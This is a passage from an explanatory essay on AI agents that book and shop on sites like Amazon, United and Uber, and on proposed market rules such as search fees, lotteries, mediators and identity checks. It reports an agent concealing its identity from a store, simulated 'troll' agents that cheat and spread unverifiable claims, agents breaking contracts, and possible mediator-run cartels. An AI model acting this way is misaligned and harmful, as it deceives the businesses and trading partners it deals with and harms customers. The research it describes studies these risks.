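In a similar dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 after repeatedly telling it to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Amazon argues that a company buying on a customer's behalf should do so openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects because shoppers who use agents see fewer advertisements.

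Perplexity has a point about Amazon's financial motive for refusing agents. Suppose Amazon earns an average of $1 in advertising from each order a person places and nothing from an order an agent places. Amazon would lose $1 on each agent order even if the agent put no load on its servers. But a store can have a financial motive and still be entitled to refuse agents, and an agent that hides what it is makes fraudulent orders harder for the store to investigate.

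A court initially ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from buying on Amazon. An appeals court overturned the temporary ban in August 2026, and Amazon then filed an amended lawsuit, according to UA.News. The appeals ruling did not settle whether an agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's.

Amazon can act against customers who use AI agents. According to Search Engine Journal, when Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, it relied on conditions that bind the shopper but not Meta, which has not agreed to them. A shopper who ignores the conditions risks their account.

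### Four rides in a busy week

Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Agents ordered four of the rides and 500 of the Uber Eats deliveries, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. That is about one order in 635,000. DoorDash delivers nearly a billion orders a quarter but had received only a few hundred from outside agents, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Airbnb's chief executive called agents' share of bookings completely insignificant. United has also detected relatively few agent bookings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*.

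The number of orders agents place is a poor measure of search load, because the complaint is that agents search without buying. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, was speaking more generally when he called the volumes "still quite modest", as quoted in Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week* adds that the activity is growing quickly. No airline has published a count of searches by agents that would show how large the load is.

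Blocking limits the number of agents on booking sites, and so does the agents' poor performance. In a simulation by the payments company Visa, 22 shopping agents completed their purchases correctly only 57% of the time. Afar's reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a flight to Cancún and waited 21 minutes for a $767 fare. An ordinary AI search found one for $138 less in under ten seconds. An agent that clicks through web pages that slowly will not overload an airline, unlike one that writes its own program to collect fares, as Shankar's did.

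Most of the harm from AI agents on booking sites is therefore still a forecast. But simpler bots have been taking scarce places for years, and governments have tried to stop them.

### Older laws against booking bots

The United States passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016. It covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues with room for more than 200 people. The act bans getting round the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also bans the sale of tickets obtained this way by anyone who took part or who knew, or should have known, how they were obtained. The act does not ban buying tickets with software, so an agent that buys two tickets for its owner through the normal queue would be legal, but it might break the law if it defeated a test designed to keep out bots.

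The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. Three New York ticket brokers accepted penalties of over $31 million but had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the commission sued another broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year. A month later it sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, partly for allegedly letting brokers exceed the limits. These cases show that bulk buying continued on a large scale long after the ban, but not how much worse it would have been without one.

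New York State's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act took effect in February 2025. It bars websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The law makes booking tables in bulk less profitable but does not prohibit it, and a diner's own agent can still take a table the instant it appears. The law's effect on ordinary diners' chances of getting a table is unclear, partly because private sales are hard to observe.

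Britain had a similar trade in driving tests. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in December 2025 that learners were waiting 22 weeks on average and that some had paid resellers up to £500 for a test that officially costs £62. In November 2025, the government had announced that only learners could book and manage their tests from spring 2026. Driving instructors had previously been able to do this for them. The government also planned to let learners change a booking only twice and move it only to a nearby test centre, which would make it harder to reserve a distant slot and swap it later. It was also bringing in military examiners to provide more tests, so a shorter queue would not prove that these rules worked.

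### Limiting and charging for searches

Companies that sell flights already work with search quotas. Duffel, which connects travel sellers to airlines, gives the example of an airline that expects at least one booking for every 1,500 searches. At a tenth of a cent per search, a seller that keeps to this limit costs the airline at most $1.50 per booking. The quota also gives the seller a reason to ask what a customer wants before it searches. However, a new seller with no bookings can make few searches, and individual travellers could easily escape a quota by opening more accounts.

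A fee per search needs no such limit. With a fee of a tenth of a cent, the agent in the earlier example would pay $5 to save its owner $2, so it would stop. A person who searched 20 times would owe 2 cents, or nothing if the site made the first hundred searches free. The site could also charge less at night, when agents with no deadline could use servers that would otherwise be idle.

To reduce wasteful searches, a fee has to apply to the searches themselves. In 2023 Air Canada added $20–30 to bookings made through the older systems that many travel agencies use, but as Business Travel News points out, a surcharge on bookings doesn't address the cost of searches by people who never book. An airline could also set a search fee far above its costs to discourage travellers from comparing fares, which would eliminate the wasteful searches but also some of the competition.

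Sites can instead reduce the computation that most searches require. Burke and OAG advocate "indicative" prices, rough estimates that a site can store and reuse until a customer is close to buying. At 200,000 searches per booking, using stored estimates for 99% of searches would leave 2,000 full calculations. Today's figure is 20,000 if every search is calculated in full. The agents would still search as often, so IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025) proposes measuring the full offers or the computing effort behind each order as well as the number of searches. Stored prices go out of date, and they work less well when an airline sets a separate price for each customer.

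### Deposits, names and lotteries

More efficient searches do not relieve a shortage of places. A deposit can help when people book more than they intend to use. Suppose a reseller books ten tables, sells four for $50 each and abandons the rest. Without a deposit, the reseller makes $200. If the restaurant keeps a $40 deposit for each abandoned table, the reseller forfeits $240 and ends up losing $40. But a reseller who sells nine of the ten takes in $450 and forfeits only $40. Deposits therefore deter resellers least at the most popular restaurants, where tables are easiest to sell, and they are hardest on customers who cannot spare the money.

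Named bookings remove the resale profit if the restaurant or venue checks who turns up. Someone who falls ill then cannot give their ticket to a friend, so the site needs to take it back and offer it to the next customer. Names alone also do not stop people from using agents to book before others can. If cancelled driving tests go to whoever sees them first, a learner whose agent checks every second will beat one who checks only after work.

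A lottery removes the reward for speed. The site might accept entries for a day and then draw the winners, giving each entry the same chance regardless of when it was sent. But a lottery rewards multiple entries. Suppose 100 learners enter a draw for ten driving tests, and a reseller enters 900 times under invented names. The learners can expect to get one test between them, and the reseller nine. If the site allows one entry per verified person and bans transfers, the learners get all ten. A lottery with identity checks suits driving tests well, since the examiner has to check each learner's identity anyway. It suits restaurants less, because diners want to know where they are eating before the day of the draw, and few would show a passport to book a table.

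Lotteries also don't account for how much each person needs the place. A learner who needs a licence to start a job has the same chance as one who is in no hurry, unless the organiser reserves some tests for urgent cases and can check that they are urgent.

### Who gets onto the list

An approved-agent list lets a site work with programs it can identify, hold their makers responsible and cut off any that misbehave. Such a list is more precise than United's ban and may become the usual arrangement. UA.News reports that Meta has agreed terms for Muse with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, while the review site Yelp admits agents only through a paid data licence.

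Requiring approval can also protect large companies from new competitors. Suppose a new agent needs contracts with 200 sites before customers find it useful, and each contract costs $20,000 in legal and technical work. Its maker would have to spend $4 million before it could compete, which Google or Microsoft could easily afford. Sites with their own assistants have a further reason to refuse, because they gain little by admitting a rival that might send customers elsewhere. Amazon's shopping assistant had more than 400 million users in a year, according to Rzeczpospolita, and Airbnb plans to launch its own travel agent in 2027.

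A fairer list would admit any agent that met published conditions, such as a limit on searches, a ban on holding places without paying, and a contact for complaints. Sites could charge approved agents the same fee per search that they charge their own agents. Target reserves the right to change its list at any time, so an approved agent could be removed even if it has followed every rule.

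## Proposed rules for markets of AI agents

Booking sites are fitting AI agents into services built for people. Some researchers have instead proposed rules for markets in which most participants would be agents. They have tested a few of these rules in simulations, but others remain untested.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a program that agents can choose to let decide for them. It announces its plan beforehand, checks which agents have delegated, and then acts only for those agents. The others still decide for themselves, whereas a taxi dispatch platform decides for every taxi.

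Suppose a mediator offers the five taxis a plan. If all five delegate to it, it sends one at random, and if any refuse, it sends every taxi that did delegate. When all delegate, there is one journey and each taxi expects 8.1/5 = 1.62. A taxi that refuses alone faces four rivals, so it gets 0.1 by driving and 0 by staying put. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for all five to delegate. Taxis also do worse by leaving as a group. If four left together, sent one taxi and shared the proceeds, the mediator would send the fifth, and the four would average 3.1/4 = 0.78.

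A taxi also risks nothing by delegating. If another taxi refuses to delegate, the mediator sends the delegating taxi into the chase, which it would have joined anyway. But a taxi gains from delegating only if all the others delegate too, so the chase remains an equilibrium.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) points out that a mediator that punishes a refuser as hard as possible also hurts the agents it acts for. Here, the four loyal taxis would get 0.1 each. Sending only two of them would be enough to deter refusal, because the refuser would then expect 10/3 − 1.9 = 1.43, still less than 1.62. The loyal four would then average 0.72.

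Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), where they looked for plans that no group of agents can gain by leaving. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they proved that when all players are in the same position, some mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff and still have everyone willing to delegate. The theory assumes that an agent cannot pretend to delegate and then act alone. A taxi mediator would therefore need control of the cars, or at least reliable data on where they are.

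### Two trials with language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such mediators with language-model agents in *CoopEval*, and believe they were the first to do so. Six models played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The agents proposed mediators, voted for one and then decided whether to delegate to it.

Ng and Shen (2026) built a barter market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Each of 18 agents made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could agree to a swap, take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing, unless both had let a mediator carry out the swap. During the 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs, called trolls, that always cheated.

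| Rule | Tewolde and colleagues: average payoff (0 = all selfish, 1 = all cooperate) | Ng and Shen: total gain of the average honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 1,209 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1,556 |
| Contracts with payments or penalties | 0.80 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 0.23–0.32 | 1,105 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | – | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | – | 1,288 |
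| Complaints to an adjudicator | – | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | – | 685 |

Mediators did well in both trials. Contracts ranked first in one but did worse than no added rule in the other, the barter market, possibly because agents there had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal. They completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without.

Ng and Shen ran the barter market only once per rule, with a single model, DeepSeek-V3. In a later run, they told the trolls to sabotage the market, and the honest agents' total rose by 14%. Differences of that size may therefore be due to chance, although the mediator's 29% lead over no added rule is larger.

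Mediation also depends on agents being able to recognise a good offer. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned an average payoff of about 0.86 with mediators, but the older GPT-4o earned only 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was best but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. When the researchers simulated owners switching to the models that earned most, the average payoff with mediators rose to 1.00.

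### What a mediator could do with its power

In both trials, the mediator was neutral code that carried out the chosen plan. A real mediator might belong to a company that wants to be paid. Under the harsh plan, a taxi that refuses gets only 0.1, so all five would accept a fee of up to 1.52 each, and the mediator could keep 7.6 of their combined 8.1. Under the milder plan, taxis would reject a fee above about 0.19, because refusing would leave them better off. Competition between mediators might also keep fees down, but if two mediators each sent a taxi to the same passenger, the taxis would be chasing the same passengers again.

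The same threat could sustain a cartel. A mediator could ask 10 on behalf of all five taxis, draw lots for the ride, and respond to any refusal by offering the ride at 1.9, the cost of the trip. Each taxi would expect to earn 1.62, instead of almost nothing when they undercut one another, and the passenger would lose the full 8.1 difference between the fare and the cost. Tewolde and colleagues briefly warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion at others' expense, but neither trial included customers who could lose from an agreement. A regulator could allow mediators to assign journeys but forbid them to set fares.

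Attackers can also turn a mediator's users against one another. In Ng and Shen's most damaging test, trolls cited real trades and added claims that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds of the attack, and those agents' total gain over the whole run was 13.3% lower than with ordinary trolls. The trolls arrived after the agents had voted on the mediator's plan, so the test did not cover attempts to capture the mediator.

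### Mediating the choice of agent

In *Position*, a paper from the Technion in Israel, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that mediation should start earlier, when owners choose which agent to deploy. Their "mediator" is anyone who bans certain tools, offers payments, recommends choices or controls what owners know. The paper contains worked examples but no trial.

In one example, two companies' agents bargain over a contract. Each company chooses a strong or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which wins that company a larger share. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first earns 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company is slightly worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the objection that intervention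 can leave some participants worse off, and also that it can do more harm than good in a market that would correct itself.

A mediator can sometimes change what agents do by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two companies' agents need to use the same message format. If both use ordinary language, the first company earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both use a structured format, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If the formats differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first company 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second does not. Ordinary language is then the first company's better choice whatever the second does, so the second uses it too, and the mediator never pays. But both companies must believe that the mediator would pay, and the second has to accept the format it likes less.

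### Separate money and equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes rules for a whole economy of agents. It describes two main ideas without testing either.

The first proposal is to limit how far trouble in agent markets can spread to the human economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. The concern is events such as the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading.

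Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully sealed market would be useless, because an agent that books a hotel has to affect the world outside. No single company or government controls how open the market's boundary is. A hotel that accepted only the agents' currency could lose customers to one that took dollars, so each business has a reason to open the boundary a little further. The researchers expect an open agent economy to emerge by default.

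The second idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent receives the same budget and bids for shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The result should pass an envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and unspent money to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and one hotel room is left. The room is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, so Ana's agent wins it for 41, leaving her with 59. Ben wouldn't swap with her, because the room and 59 credits are worth 99 to him and he still has 100 to spend on later requests. Ana wouldn't swap either, since she values what she has at 129. If they had bid in dollars and Ben were richer, he might have won the room even though it mattered less to him.

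Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they bid. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and they note that people without agents would not be represented in the auction. If users could buy credits from one another, wealthier users could buy larger budgets. An owner could also get ten budgets by registering under ten names.

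### Who is behind an agent

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests allocation caps if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce slots. But a cap on each agent does little if one owner can run many. In the mediator's draw, an owner who registered one taxi under five names would hold five of nine entries and expect 4.5, leaving 0.9 for each of the others. The other owners would still do better by delegating than by racing, but they too would have a reason to register extra names.

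Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain in *The Coasean Singularity?* that ordinary log-ins do not stop a person from logging in and then starting an agent, or from opening new accounts after a ban. They describe a stricter check called proof of personhood. The World Foundation's version scans a person's iris to establish that they are unique, and an app then lets them prove this to others. Government digital identities can confirm particular facts about a person. A service could attach a reputation to either kind of identity.

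Shahidi and colleagues say that proof of personhood can preserve privacy, though it would need mass adoption. A website may need to confirm only that a visitor is a unique person. But someone has to collect an iris scan first, and people can't replace an iris as they would a password. If every site received the same identifier, companies could combine their records on a person, so a safer scheme would issue a different identifier for each site.

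Identity checks would not stop a reseller from paying hundreds of people to lend their names. Iris scans cannot identify companies, so a company's fleet would need some form of business registration, and its owner could set up subsidiaries to register more than once. The checks also burden newcomers. People without the accepted documents could not take part, and a small developer might have to satisfy several schemes before any site admitted its agent, much as with approved-agent lists.

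Charging for each request avoids having to count owners, because a hundred agents that make one request each pay as much as one agent that makes a hundred. According to Shahidi and colleagues, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has already introduced a "pay-per-crawl" feature that lets sites charge agents for access.

### Reputations, bonds and liability

New names also weaken reputations. Ng and Shen's market updated each agent's score after every trade:

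new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result,

where the result is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for cheating. Every agent starts with a score of 1. One that cheats five times in a row falls to 0.59, but under a new name it would be back at 1. Starting newcomers at 0 would remove that advantage, but an honest newcomer would then reach only 0.65 after ten good trades.

False names cannot explain all of the poor results for reputation. In the barter market, reputation scores worked less well than communication alone even before the first trolls arrived. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, agents cooperated less when they also saw the history of their partners' earlier partners.

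A bond is money that an owner deposits and loses if the agent breaks the rules. If a false signal earns $3 and the service catches one in ten, a bond of more than $30 makes cheating unprofitable. An owner who wanted a new name would also have to post another bond. Bonds are less effective at limiting the number of agents, because honest owners get their money back. At 5% interest, a $30 bond costs only $1.50 a year, so wealthy owners could afford thousands of agents, though a newcomer might struggle to find the cash.

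Ng and Shen's contracts similarly set a breach penalty, worth twice the value of one traded unit, yet agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The fixed penalty may have been too small to deter breaches of large trades, or agents may have promised goods they did not have.

Owner liability makes the owner pay for harm caused by any copy of the agent, so running copies under different names doesn't avoid liability if the service can trace them to the owner. If the law required no proof of intent, the owner would also be liable if a trading program learned on its own to place decoy orders. But an owner may be unable to pay, as the New York ticket brokers were. A bond posted in advance secures some of the money.

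Liability also depends on victims finding it worthwhile to make a claim. In the barter market, a successful complaint cost 1 unit and brought 3 in compensation, but Ng and Shen report that the fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged agents from complaining. Liability is even less suited to crowding. When a fifth taxi joins the chase, each of the other four loses 0.5, which is too little for any of them to sue over but easy to include in a charge.

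### Releasing a model to change the rules

Companies may also try to influence which rules a regulator chooses. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a "poisoned apple", a new model that changes the regulator's choice even though nobody ends up using it.

In their example, Alice and Bob each pick a language model to bargain for them. The regulator sets the rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages and how many rounds they have, and wants the fairest result. An equal split scores 1 for fairness, and a 55–45 split scores 0.99. Alice then releases model E, which Bob can use too:

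| Situation | Fairness | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A to D, old rules | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| E available, old rules | 0.976 | – | – |
| E available, new rules | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use E and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to the new rules, under which neither side uses E. Alice still gains from the switch, and Bob loses.

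To see how often this could happen, the researchers used 80,100 recorded games between 13 language models to calculate the effect of adding each model to every possible set of the others. Many of these additions helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the new model went unused and the harm came with a change of rules.

Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the problem more common, raising its rate from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator sought fairness. The regulator then chose a combination of rules and bans, so a release had more ways to change its decision. The problem eventually became less common when the regulator could ban many models.

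Shapira and colleagues say they have not shown the effect in any deployed market. Their calculation measures how often a release would shift the rules, not how often a company could foresee this or would find it worth the cost of building a model. The regulator in their calculation also knows the outcome under every set of rules and always picks the best, even when the improvement is tiny.

A regulator could resist by announcing that it will change the rules only if fairness falls by more than a set amount, such as 0.05. Alice could no longer trigger the switch with E, but she could still use E under the old rules. The regulator would have to tolerate the smaller loss of fairness. The regulator could not ignore new models altogether, because the old rules were no longer the best choice after 43–53% of releases.
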